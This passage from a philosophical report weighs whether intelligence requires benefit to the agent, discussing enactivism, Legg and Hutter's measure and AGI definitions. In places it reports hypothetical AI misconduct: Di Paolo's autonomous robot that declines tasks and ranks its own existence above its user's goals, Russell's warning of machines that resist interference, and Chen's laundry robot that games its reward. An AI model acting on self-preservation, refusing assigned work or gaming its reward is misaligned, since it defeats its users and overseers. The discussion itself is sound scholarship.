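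More generally, Barrett complains that enactive writers leave the nature of value ambiguous even after they add adaptivity. "Good for the cell" might mean only that something keeps the cell alive, which Maturana could accept as a useful way of talking, or it might mean that the outcome matters to the cell. The chemistry of runs and tumbles supports the weaker meaning, and it's hard to see what further fact about a bacterium would establish the stronger one.

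### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran and colleagues turned these ideas into a test with three conditions.

*Individuality* means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A cell sets its own boundary, and its identity is, in Jonas's phrase, "owned by, not loaned to its subject". A desk, a lamp and a computer, by contrast, make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them.

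*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is the source of its activity. This is harder to define than it looks. If the test were who supplies the energy, a gliding bird would not be acting, since the wind does most of the work. Statistics do not settle it either, because a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it move in almost the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues look instead at who changes the conditions of the interaction. Let *S* be the state of the agent and *E* the state of its environment. Each affects the other:

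d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*)  and  d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*)

So far the two are on an equal footing. But *F* and *G* also depend on background conditions, such as whether there is ground underfoot, and at certain moments the agent can alter one of these, *p*, through its own state:

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

The diver's leg muscles replace solid rock with free fall. The person who slipped did nothing of the kind.

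*Normativity* means that the system regulates its activity by a norm that comes from its own organisation. A Parkinson's tremor comes from the patient's body but does not serve any of the patient's norms.

In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Barandiaran and Almendros applied the same three conditions to language models. The last row of the table shows their conclusion, and the other rows come from the 2009 paper.

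| System | Marks itself off? | Source of the activity? | Follows its own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No: the container holds it together | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No: the flow is ordinary physics | Yes, if the flow helps the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No: the mother does the warming | Yes: the kitten needs the warmth | No |
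| Bacterium whose metabolism steers its swimming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language model | No | Only in part | No | No |

Barandiaran and colleagues count any living thing as an agent, but they do not require an agent to be alive. It must be a network of processes, each of which depends on another and would run down alone, and the network must adjust its interactions with the world in ways that help to keep it going. They add that researchers should not treat a system as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms imposed from outside, such as maximising a fixed function. This rules out most of the systems that machine learning researchers call agents.

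The 2009 paper, however, defines agency, not intelligence. Getting an agent-benefit definition of intelligence from it requires the further claim that only agents of this kind can be intelligent. Barandiaran and Almendros do not go that far. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks" and deny that it is an autonomous agent, but they also say that its results closely resemble those that take a high level of intelligence in people. They criticise writers who dismiss language models as mere statistics, because doing so hides what the models can do.

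### What a language model says and what it is

The case against the language model rests mostly on individuality. Engineers produce the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and ordinary use leaves them unchanged. This is true even if the model writes nonsense all day, whereas a cell that built the wrong proteins all day would die. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), an essay that draws on an interview with Di Paolo, says of the language model that "what it says has no bearing on what it is".

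This is too strong in general, because a model's answers during training do change its weights. In the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues, agents that wrote too much went bankrupt and the program deleted them. But neither case meets the enactive conditions. The training program changes the weights to suit its designers, whether or not the change preserves anything about the model. The bankrupt agents never detected that their money was running out, so they could not act on it, and they lacked adaptivity for the same reason a candle flame does.

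A harder case would be an AI agent that could see its balance, earn money and pay for its own computing. It would have something to lose and could act to avoid losing it. Its actions would still not produce its weights or chips, but a person does not produce food or oxygen either. Enactivists would have to reply that a person turns food into their own body, while the agent only rents its parts.

### A machine that would care about itself

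Di Paolo does not think such a machine is impossible. He calls it a "free artifact" and says it would need a body, though not necessarily a humanoid one. The body would consist of parts that depend on one another and on exchanges with the environment, in an arrangement that could fail at any time, so that the machine has a stake in getting things right.

Di Paolo's example is a robot that learns skills only by using them and loses the ones it doesn't practise. Using a skill heats the robot up, but it needs its skills to bring its temperature and energy back to safe levels, so it has to practise enough to keep those skills without overheating. Di Paolo suggests that if someone asked the robot to do a job, it might reply, "Do you really need me to do that?", and propose tomorrow instead. When he taught at the University of Sussex, he used to ask students whether they really wanted an autonomous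 robot, because it would probably refuse to go to Mars.

According to Di Paolo, a system that intrinsically cared would not put its user's goals ahead of its own existence. Quanta Magazine concludes that self-preservation has to be the core goal and cannot be a subgoal, whereas the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argues that a capable agent would derive it from whatever goal people gave it. Di Paolo is describing what a machine would need in order to care about existing for its own sake, which this report calls basic self-preservation. His account doesn't rule out that a machine without those features could protect itself as a means to something else.

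The free artefact would probably be a worse servant for dangerous or exhausting work. But sheepdogs, horses and human employees all maintain themselves, and people have found them very useful, partly because the food or wages they need come from those they work for. Even if survival is the core goal of every living thing, some living things can overrule it. People volunteer for space flight, and Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, note that humans can suppress or even sacrifice self-preservation for long-term commitments and social values.

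The essay also infers that real autonomy would make an AI system "far less powerful", because it would have moods and interests and would not work around the clock. This confuses usefulness with ability, since a mathematician who refuses to work on Sundays is less convenient to employ but no worse at mathematics.

### Having a problem and solving one

Egbert and Barandiaran (2022), in *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box*, argue that AI research has concentrated on only part of what minds do. They define a problem as a situation plus a standard for judging whether behaviour in it succeeds. By that definition almost anything solves problems, even a bottle lid, which prevents spills. The definition makes problem-solving easy to measure, which is why AI relies on benchmarks, but it leaves out whose problem is being solved. A self-driving car that takes a hungry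 passenger to a restaurant solves the passenger's problem, while a bacterium swimming towards food solves its own.

To show how a machine might come to have a problem of its own, Egbert and Barandiaran simulated a two-wheeled robot with no assigned task in a square arena with a moving source of light or sound. The robot's controller records how its sensors and motors are changing, and when the robot meets a similar situation again, the controller repeats what it did before. In unfamiliar situations, the robot moves at random. Each record starts with a weight of 1,000 and loses 5 per unit of time, so without reinforcement it disappears after 200 units. Returning to the same situation strengthens the record. Egbert and Barandiaran compare the records to paths across a campus lawn, which survive only if enough students keep walking on them.

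Stable habits emerged from the random movement. The robot analysed in detail sometimes chased the light and sometimes avoided it. One pattern formed at around time 250, disappeared from the robot's behaviour, and came back at around time 1,250, before its records had faded completely. A habit here depends on records that only repeating the habit maintains, so it has something like a need to happen again.

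The simulation makes a vague idea precise, and it also exposes a limit of the view. A robot circling a lamp out of habit maintains a pattern, but nobody would call it clever. A habit can also maintain itself while harming whoever has it, as with smoking, which Egbert and Barandiaran themselves give as an example of a self-reinforcing habit. Self-maintenance may explain how anything comes to have problems, but it does not explain what makes one system better than another at solving them, which is what most people want to know when they ask how intelligent something is.

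### Does it matter where a goal comes from?

An engineer could take two copies of the model that proved VP ≠ VNP and wire one so that its hardware burns out unless it finds a proof. That copy would then have something to lose, but if both ran the same computation, they would produce the same proof. If intelligence means how well a system pursues a goal, where the goal came from makes no difference here.

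A defender of the enactive view can answer that the view is about whether a system has goals at all, not how well it pursues them. Unless the system's own organisation generates a norm, there are only physical events that an observer has chosen to score. But mathematicians did supply a standard of success for the proof, and Lean checked the proof against it. The fact that this standard was not the model's own shows something about the model's agency, but it does not make the proof any less of an achievement.

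A better answer is that having something at stake affects what a system can do. In a benchmark, unlike in life, somebody has already defined the problem. Egbert and Barandiaran cite Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, who held that intelligence consists mainly in acting well before anyone has worked out what the problem is. Perhaps only a system with needs can tell what matters when nobody has defined the problem for it.

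A researcher could test this claim by putting a system that has no needs into unfamiliar games without instructions and seeing whether it works out the aim. If it did, needs would not be necessary for finding out what a situation requires. A defender could still make the narrower claim that needs are necessary for finding something worth doing where nobody has set an aim, because success in games designed to have one would not show otherwise.

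### The thermostat and the homeostat

A thermostat clearly fails the enactive test. People choose the temperature, and the thermostat's parts last just as long whether or not it keeps the room at that temperature.

The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby built the *homeostat* in the 1940s. It had four linked units, each with a swinging needle whose position affected the other three. If a needle went outside a set range, a switch kept changing that unit's settings at random until the needles settled. If Ashby reversed one of the connections, the machine would find new settings that kept the needles in range. The range stood for the limits within which an animal has to keep things like body temperature to survive. Egbert and Barandiaran count Ashby among the forerunners of their own approach.

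The homeostat still fails, because nothing happens to it when a needle stays out of range. It also changes its settings only after a needle has left the range, while Di Paolo's adaptivity requires a system to act before it reaches its limits. If both faults were fixed, so that the machine responded to early warnings and a needle leaving the range melted a coil, it would have something to lose, but its parts would still not produce one another. If the enactive view requires parts that produce one another, hardly any machine could pass, perhaps not even Di Paolo's robot. If having something to lose is enough, an ordinary computer that slows down to avoid overheating comes close to passing. Di Paolo's robot falls somewhere between these two standards, and it is not clear where to draw the line.

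### Taking biology as the model without the benefit condition

Giovanni Pezzulo, a cognitive scientist in Rome, and Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, agree with the enactive writers that organisms are autopoietic and set their own goals. But they define intelligence as flexible problem-solving, starting from a phrase attributed to the psychologist William James, "a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it". Ashby's homeostat meets that standard fairly well.

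Pezzulo and Levin's best examples come from bodies rather than brains. Barium makes the heads of planarian flatworms disintegrate. The worms then change the activity of only a handful of genes and grow new heads that work in barium, although nothing in their history had exposed them to this problem. In newts, eight to ten cells normally join to form the wall of a kidney tubule. When experimenters made the cells enormous, a single cell bent around on itself to form the same tube. In both cases the body reaches the same end by different means, and Pezzulo and Levin can call that intelligent without deciding whether the tube matters to the cell.

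Pezzulo and Levin do not exclude machines in advance. A simple loop that runs through a list of numbers probably has no flexibility, but some sorting algorithms can work around defects, and they think that only experiments can show which systems qualify. They propose to place organisms and machines on three separate scales:

- *flexibility*, the ability to reach a goal by different means and in new conditions
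- *scalability*, the ability to take on new kinds of problem and set new goals
- *autonomy*, which includes keeping oneself going and protecting one's own goals

A bacterium is highly autonomous but not very flexible. A generative AI system can be very flexible within tasks people set, but its designers supply its data, rewards and aims. Pezzulo and Levin say that autonomy is a precondition for everything else in organisms, "but not necessarily in artificial systems".

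Pezzulo and Levin do expect autonomy to help machines. Most AI systems learn by passively absorbing data and struggle to keep learning without losing old skills, whereas animals learn throughout their lives by acting to meet their own needs. Pezzulo and Levin suspect that these differences are connected. If so, self-maintaining machines should cope better with new problems than machines without needs, and engineers can test this by building them. An agent-benefit definition can't be tested this way, because it makes self-maintenance part of what "intelligence" means.

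## Intelligence as success at any goal

A task-success definition leaves the value of self-maintenance to be tested by experiment. It also lets researchers compare a crow, a child and a program on the same puzzle without deciding which of them are alive. Legg and Hutter want a single scale for people, dogs, flies, robots and programs without bodies. IQ cannot provide one, because an IQ score only places a person relative to other people. An agent-benefit definition could provide one only after someone had settled whether anything is good for a chatbot and, if so, what.

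Psychologists already measure human ability this way. The US Army once used the Army Alpha and Army Beta tests to classify recruits. The results served the army, and some recruits might have been better off with lower scores, but that would not make the tests a worse measure of their abilities. Similarly, a locksmith uses the same skill to open a stranger's door as to open her own.

A drawback of this definition is that it counts only performance. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that seems intelligent but only looks up its answers in an impossibly large table. Legg and Hutter reply that they do not care how a system works if it can solve a huge range of problems. They also hold that understanding and consciousness matter only if they affect performance. For readers who find this unsatisfying, adding a benefit condition would not exclude Block's machine, since a large enough table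 could also list the right move for staying alive in every situation.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent receives an observation and a reward from its environment, then takes an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, the coins and the payout rule are the environment, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player eventually notices and changes the guess.

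The measure adds up how well an agent would do in every such game:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent: a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ (mu) is an environment: a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward after any such history.
- Σ means that the terms are added up over every μ in a set *E*, which contains all the environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
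- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
- Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's *universal intelligence*.

The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. When asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

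Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of one bit and two bits, so that their weights are 1/2 and 1/4.

| | Reward in the simpler environment (weight 1/2) | Reward in the more complex one (weight 1/4) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.45 + 0.025 = 0.475 |
| Agent B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45 |

Agent A scores higher overall, although it nearly fails in one of the two environments. If both environments had equal weight, Agent B would score higher. Over the full set of environments, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program, which records the reward that followed each action in each situation and usually repeats the best action. That program gains at least something in almost every environment.

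V is an expectation, so bad luck does not lower an agent's score. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" He hands over the note after a yes and pockets it after a no. By the thirteenth note a sensible player has learned to say yes, but the man has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A player not intelligent enough to see the pattern might say no and live. The sensible player still made the more intelligent choice. Defenders of agent-benefit definitions can make the same allowance for bad luck, because fitness is also an expected quantity.

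Chen objects that defining intelligence by external reward favours greedy agents, such as the child who eats one marshmallow now instead of waiting for more. This doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure, because V counts reward over the whole interaction. In one of their environments, a playground slide, resting at the bottom gives a small reward every turn. Climbing gives nothing, but sliding down on the next turn gives sixteen times what resting would have given on that turn. An agent that looks only one turn ahead stays at the bottom and scores worse. Chen also says that a good final result may come more from luck than from foresight. That is true of a single game, but V averages over every way the game could go.

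### Fitness as a fixed reward

The reward in this framework comes from the environment. If someone changed the coin game to reward wrong guesses, the same player would have a new goal. So the goal need not be the agent's own, and reaching it need not benefit the agent.

Legg and Hutter concede that this is a simplification, since the universe does not hand out rewards to anyone. They say that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that looks at the state of the environment and decides what reward to give. This makes it possible to write a fitness definition in the same notation. Split each environment μ into a world *w* and a reward rule *r*. A task-success definition adds up performance over every combination of a world and a rule. A fitness definition uses the same worlds but only one rule:

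Υ_fitness(π) = Σ weight(*w*) × V(π, *w*, *r*_fitness)

For example, if a world can support at most *N* of the agent's offspring, *r*_fitness might give a reward of 1/*N* for each one. A survival version might give 1/*T* for each day the agent stays alive, up to *T* days. The rest of the scheme does not change.

Suppose the simpler environment in the table rewards survival and the more complex one rewards proving theorems. A fitness definition counts only rewards for survival, so A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.30. A program that proves every theorem but cannot keep itself running scores 0.25 on the full sum and 0 on the fitness sum. Both definitions use the same idea of doing well and differ only in which rewards they count.

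The full sum includes worlds that reward survival, so an agent with a score close to the maximum would also do well in the simple worlds of this kind. But being good at survival does not guarantee a high score, since a bacterium that is excellent at leaving descendants may be hopeless at everything else.

The comparison has limits. Legg and Hutter's agent receives its reward and can learn from it, whereas a bacterium receives no signal of how many descendants it has. It swims towards sugar because natural selection favoured that tendency. In the fitness version, *r* is a score that an observer keeps. The scheme also does not treat the agent's death as a special case, which matters for the later question of whether reward-maximising agents would protect themselves. Finally, the comparison fits Lee and Trewavas but not the enactive approach. Di Paolo would say that a reward rule written by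 an observer is not the agent's own norm, even if it rewards staying alive.

### Whose objectives?

*Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Norvig, 1995), the standard AI textbook, defines the right action as the one that makes the agent most successful. It calls the criteria for success the *performance measure*. A lecture slide from the National University of Singapore gives the example of a vacuum cleaner, whose performance measure could include the dirt it picks up, the time it takes, the electricity it uses and the noise it makes. These all matter to the householder but not to the vacuum cleaner, which is successful only in the sense that somebody is scoring it.

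The score can also differ from what the person wants. Chen describes a laundry robot that earns reward for washing dirty clothes, so it starts to soil clean ones and does very well by its performance measure.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the textbook, later decided that the problem lies in the definition. He writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that AI researchers took over an old idea from philosophy and economics: people are intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives. The researchers then replaced "people" with "machines". Russell thinks the original definition is reasonable because people, unlike machines, are entitled to pursue their own objectives. He concludes that "a more sensible definition of AI would have machines pursuing *our* objectives".

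People can seldom state their objectives completely, so Russell wants machines to start out uncertain about what people prefer and to learn it from what they do. He models this as an *assistance game*, in which the human knows the payoff and the robot has to maximise it without being told what it is. Like fitness, this payoff is a score that the agent does not directly receive. Russell compares the human and the robot to an employer and an employee, but adds that the robot, unlike the employee, "has no interests of its own".

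Russell's proposal is nearly the opposite of an agent-benefit definition. Lee says that a machine that serves people is not truly intelligent, while Russell says that AI's purpose should be to serve people. His proposal is sensible advice about what to build, but it works less well as a measure of intelligence, because entitlement has nothing to do with ability. A swindler is not entitled to other people's savings but may still be very clever at getting them. Russell's own warning also depends on the older sense of "intelligence." He expects a sufficiently capable machine with a badly chosen objective to gather resources and resist interference, and such a machine is dangerous because it is good at achieving an objective that people do not share.

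### Limited time and limited knowledge

People who favour a benefit condition often want to avoid counting thermostats and calculators as intelligent. The computer scientist Pei Wang excludes them without such a condition. Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". The system has finite memory and speed, and new tasks on any subject can arrive at any moment and must be finished in time. A sorting program does not qualify because it already has a complete procedure for its one problem.

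Wang uses "adapt" in a narrower sense than the biological one. The adaptation has to happen within one system's lifetime and draw on its own experience, so evolutionary changes to a species don't count. Adaptation is also an attempt, so a system that adjusts sensibly to its past has adapted even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes things worse. For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, such as instinct in animals or ordinary computation in machines.

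The theorem-proving model is a borderline case. Its weights do not change in ordinary use, so its ability looks fixed, but it began without a procedure for proving VP ≠ VNP and could not try every possible proof. Wang's criterion is whether the system's knowledge is insufficient when the task starts.

Legg and Hutter think that putting limited resources into the definition is either superfluous or wrong. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. Wang replies that every intelligence test has a time limit, and that people do not usually consider checking every possibility an intelligent way to solve a problem. AIXI, Hutter's name for the agent with the highest possible Υ, does essentially that, and no real computer could run it. The rat example shows that hardware should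 not count, but Wang's point is about time, and he seems to be right about that. Legg and Hutter themselves say that someone who eventually solves a problem by trying a vast number of solutions may not need much intelligence.

In 2019 François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, proposed another alternative, defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. If two beginners reach the same standard at chess, one after fifty games and the other after five thousand, the first has shown more intelligence in this sense. Legg and Hutter's measure captures part of this, because an agent that learns slowly loses reward in the meantime, but it does not separate what the agent learned from what its designers built in. Neither Wang nor Chollet includes benefit to the agent in his definition.

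### Definitions in current use

Chen's survey of January 2026 examines six ways to define intelligence: by IQ tests, complex problem-solving, maximising reward, adapting to an environment, learning efficiency and prediction. Chen reports an earlier poll of researchers and engineers in which Wang's definition was the most popular of nine, with 56% agreeing or strongly agreeing. The word "adapt" may have helped, because it can refer to either a benefit to the agent or success at a task. Chen notes that for living things it usually means gaining an advantage in survival or reproduction. For a machine, it might mean that a face-recognition system trained in Japan also works in Kenya.

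Much of the current argument is about *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper scores models on ten equally weighted abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, reasoning, working memory and speed. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. More capable models have appeared since.

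None of the ten abilities involves looking after oneself. Hendrycks expects competition to make AI selfish, but his definition of AGI does not mention selfishness. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that this kind of definition also leaves out autonomous agency and does not specify whether performing well when prompted is enough. A system that did nothing until it was asked a question could apparently score 100%.

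OpenAI's 2018 charter instead describes AGI in terms of economic value, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Economic value is value to the people who pay for the work. A system can be autonomous in the sense of working without supervision and still pursue only the aims of whoever runs it, unlike Di Paolo's free artefact. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately avoid the economic measure, and say that they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI.

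American law is more explicit that the goals come from people. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of "human-defined objectives". The Act defines a technology for policy purposes, not intelligence in general, so it does not conflict with Lee. He could cite it to support his view that present-day AI works on problems chosen by people.

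### Can a goal be read into anything?

AI researchers use "agent" broadly. Russell applies it to people, robots, corporations, nations and thermostats. A critic could go further and say that a stone rolling downhill has the goal of reaching the valley. If observers can attribute any goal they like, everything is perfectly intelligent by this definition, because its goal can be whatever it already does.

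Legg and Hutter's measure avoids this because the environment sets the goal before the agent acts. A stone does the same thing whatever the reward, so it gets only the reward for doing nothing. That is more than zero, since some environments give high rewards whatever the agent does. But an agent that acts at random also gets such rewards, and Legg and Hutter put it at the bottom of the scale, leaving aside agents that try to do badly.

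Nobody sets a wild animal's goal in advance, so an observer has to infer it. The observer can then block the animal's path and see whether it finds another way to the goal. A fox, for example, can go around a ridge that would stop a rolling stone. Pezzulo and Levin use this Jamesian test, which does not depend on whether reaching the goal benefits the fox.

A more serious difficulty is that a score reflects effort as well as ability. Chen compares a program built to maximise its score in a puzzle game with a person who may give up some points to have more fun. Similarly, a crow that ignores a puzzle box may be stupid, or it may not be hungry. Success at a goal set by someone else is good evidence of ability, but failure is good evidence of inability only if the agent was trying to succeed. So although a task-success definition does not mention the agent's own ends, a tester may need to know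 about them to interpret a low score.

### Who chooses the tasks?

Lee's question of who picks the problem also applies to every test of task success. Legg and Hutter raise it against their rivals, pointing out that a program made of special routines for common IQ questions might score respectably and be next to useless at anything else. They instead include every environment a computer could simulate and weight each by its complexity, so that no culture or species picks the problems.

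This does not entirely remove the choice, because complexity depends on the reference computer. Suppose another computer has a one-bit program for the second environment in the table and a two-bit program for the first. The weights then swap, so agent A gets 0.9/4 + 0.1/2 = 0.275, B still gets 0.45, and the ranking reverses. Legg and Hutter accept that rankings can change. Switching computers can change the weights only by a limited factor, and they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference computer is simple. But they know of no elegant way to remove it.

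Nobody can calculate Υ exactly either, because no program can work out K for every environment. A practical test has to use a sample of tasks and a substitute for K. José Hernández-Orallo's *C-Test*, which Legg and Hutter describe, does this with letter sequences. The sequence "a, d, g, j", which continues with "m", has a complexity of 9, and the harder sequences go up to at least 14. People's results on the test were intuitively reasonable. According to Legg and Hutter, the test's weakness is that the person taking it only predicts and never acts on anything.

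GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100 on the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues, but it would have scored 29 out of 30 if the test had covered only general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. Reporting more than one number can reduce the dependence on weights. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes a 2023 framework by Morris and colleagues that separates depth, or performance on particular tasks, from breadth across tasks. Under such a framework, agent A has more depth and agent B has more breadth, and nobody has to decide which is more intelligent overall.

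Testers also have to choose what equipment to allow. Chen imagines a person inside a robot with superhuman strength and speed. The pair can solve more problems than the person alone, but the person has not become more intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out motor skills. A tester who wanted to include them could give every candidate the same body.

An agent-benefit definition removes only some of these choices. It fixes the reward, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each kind of environment, as with the crow and the tardigrade.

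## What counts as a benefit, and who the agent is

An agent-benefit definition also has to specify what a benefit is, and the word has at least three readings. On the *aim reading*, an agent benefits whenever it gets what it is trying to get. On the *biological reading*, it benefits when its behaviour keeps it viable or helps it leave copies of its genes. On the *welfare reading*, it benefits when its life goes better for it. People seldom need to say which one they mean because the three often occur together, as when a hungry hiker finds blackberries.

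The readings give different results in harder cases, and each creates a problem for the benefit condition. On the aim reading, every success is a benefit, so the condition adds almost nothing to a definition based on task success. The biological and welfare readings are more restrictive, but they exclude some acts that almost anyone would call clever.

### Benefit as getting what one aims at

Economists have had the same difficulty with "self-interest". Francis Edgeworth's first principle of economics, stated in 1881, was that every agent acts only from self-interest, although he thought real people were mostly "impure" egoists. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen showed how carefully chosen definitions can make the principle true of nearly everybody.

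Suppose a nurse gives her only concert ticket to a colleague. An economist who uses the theory of *revealed preference* infers that she preferred giving the ticket away to keeping it. The economist defines her utility as a number that is higher for whatever she prefers, so she maximised her own utility by giving the ticket away. By the same reasoning, if she had kept the ticket, she would have maximised her utility by keeping it. As Sen points out, a consistent person maximises their own utility on these definitions even if they are "a raving altruist".

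The theory still makes one claim that could be false, which is that people choose consistently. If the nurse made the opposite choice the next day and her tastes hadn't changed, no single ranking would fit both choices. But people can choose consistently without being selfish, and the theory would make the same predictions without the word "self-interest".

The aim reading, like Chen's wide sense of "benefit", leaves only the restriction that the goals must be the agent's own. If a goal that programmers install counts as a chess program's own, the program benefits by winning and the condition excludes nothing. If such a goal does not count, the condition excludes the program because of where its goal came from, regardless of who gains from the win.

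Sen wanted to keep choice and welfare separate. He argued that choices are not the only evidence of a person's welfare, and that a choice may be a compromise in which welfare is only one consideration. The post *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) quotes his distinction between two ways of caring about others. If hearing about torture makes you sick, your concern is *sympathy*, and stopping the torture makes you better off. If you feel no worse but think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your concern is *commitment*.

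### Clever acts that leave the agent worse off

Acting out of commitment to others can take as much ingenuity as acting for personal gain. Imagine two forgers who work out the same way to copy a passport's watermark. One sells passports at high prices, while the other gives them to refugees, earns nothing and risks prison. On the welfare reading of benefit, only the first forger's work is intelligent, although the watermark was equally hard for both to copy.

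A defender might answer that the second forger is behaving irrationally, and therefore not intelligently. In *Reasons and persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) argued against the view of rationality behind this answer, and held that it is often rational to act against one's own best interests. On the *self-interest theory*, as a review in The New York Review of Books explains, it is rational for each person to make their own life go as well as possible as a whole. On the rival *present-aim theory*, it is rational to do what best achieves the aims one has now. The second forger's main aim is to get refugees across a border, so on the present-aim theory the forgery is rational.

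One of Parfit's arguments, which Rabinowicz (2016) summarises, is that the self-interest theory treats people and times inconsistently. Take a smoker who does not care about getting lung disease in thirty years. On the self-interest theory, the smoker should care, because their future preferences count as much as their present ones, but they may ignore the preferences of everyone else in the room. The smoker can therefore excuse indifference to a harm by saying that it will happen to someone else, but not by saying that it will happen later. Parfit thought that a theory should accept both excuses or neither.

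Parfit's argument is about rationality, and an act can be clever without being rational, like a brilliantly planned robbery of an empty safe. So his argument does not prove that the second forger is intelligent, though it removes the defender's reason for denying it.

### A bee, a parent, an addict and a mathematician

| | Aim reading | Biological reading | Welfare reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker bee stings a bear and dies | Benefits, if defending the hive is her aim | Loses her life, but saves relatives who carry her genes | Loses, if a bee has any welfare |
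| A parent takes night shifts to pay for a child's treatment | Benefits if the child recovers | Benefits, but only if the child is a genetic relative | Depends on how much the child's recovery improves the parent's own life |
| An addict tricks three doctors into prescribing the same drug | Benefits | Loses | Probably loses |
| A childless mathematician proves a hard theorem | Benefits | Gains little beyond a salary | Probably benefits |

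Whether the bee benefits in the biological sense depends on what is counted. She usually has no offspring, and stinging a bear kills her, so she doesn't benefit if the measure is her own survival or descendants. But the bees she protects include her mother and sisters, who share many of her genes, so she does benefit if the measure is copies of those genes.

The parent's case raises another problem for the biological reading of benefit. An adoptive parent may find the same clinic, negotiate the same discount and manage the same work shifts as a biological parent, yet on this reading only the biological parent's efforts are intelligent. That cannot be right if "intelligent" is supposed to describe how well the two of them think.

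The addict's plan may be ingenious, but getting the drug is a bad idea, which seems to favour a benefit condition. Calling the plan unintelligent on the welfare reading requires a theory of welfare. If welfare is pleasure, the addict gains something tonight and probably loses more later. If it is getting what one wants, the addict gains. If it consists of things on a list, such as health and friendship, the addict loses. Parfit (1984), in the appendix *What makes someone's life go best*, rejected the desire theory partly because it counts desires that we would prefer not to have. He leaned towards combining pleasure with the list. On the welfare reading, people who disagree with him about welfare would also disagree about who is intelligent.

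The biological reading of benefit is least plausible for the mathematician. Few people would say that how much intelligence a theorem shows depends on how many children its discoverer had.

### Benefit in typical conditions

The best repair builds on the defence of the drowned rescuer. The test is whether an ability benefits its owners in typical conditions, or whether it spread by helping the genes of those who had it. Planning ahead usually helps people, so the addict's planning can be intelligent even when it does harm. The mathematician uses powers of reasoning that helped earlier people find food and allies. The bee's defence of the hive helps her genes. This version gives sensible answers in all four cases and fits the biologist's interest in why abilities exist.

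Under this repair, no particular act has to benefit anyone, so the condition no longer helps to decide whether a given plan was clever. The repair also depends on how finely we divide abilities. Reasoning in general is useful to have, but a talent for proving theorems in algebra may benefit its owner very little. If we judge only the broad ability, the theorem-proving model seems to pass, because it too can reason. A defender can add that the ability must benefit systems of the same kind. We would then have to look at what typically happens to AI models that reason well, which is that companies run more copies of them.

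Counting benefit to genes raises a further problem, because the one who gains need not be the one who acts. The bee dies, so its relatives receive the benefit. Lee accepts a similar separation when he credits the worm with the snail's behaviour. But if relatives can receive the benefit, a defender of the benefit requirement needs some reason why a machine's users cannot. The obvious reason is that an animal's genes are part of the animal and help to build it, whereas users are not part of the machine. This difference is real, but it concerns how the agent is made rather than whether the agent itself benefits.

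### Should intelligence benefit other people too?

Carlo Cipolla's partly joking 1976 essay, *The Basic Laws of Human Stupidity*, requires more of intelligence than benefit to the actor. Quartz's *The five universal laws of human stupidity* lists his four types of people: intelligent people benefit both themselves and others, bandits benefit themselves at others' expense, helpless people benefit others at their own expense, and stupid people cause problems for others without any clear gain for themselves.

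Under this scheme, a successful swindler is not intelligent, and the forger who helps refugees is helpless. The model that proved VP ≠ VNP falls on the line between intelligent and helpless, since mathematicians gained while the model apparently neither gained nor lost. Cipolla's types sort the effects of people's actions well, but they are a poor guide to ability, since some bandits have to be very clever to stay out of prison.

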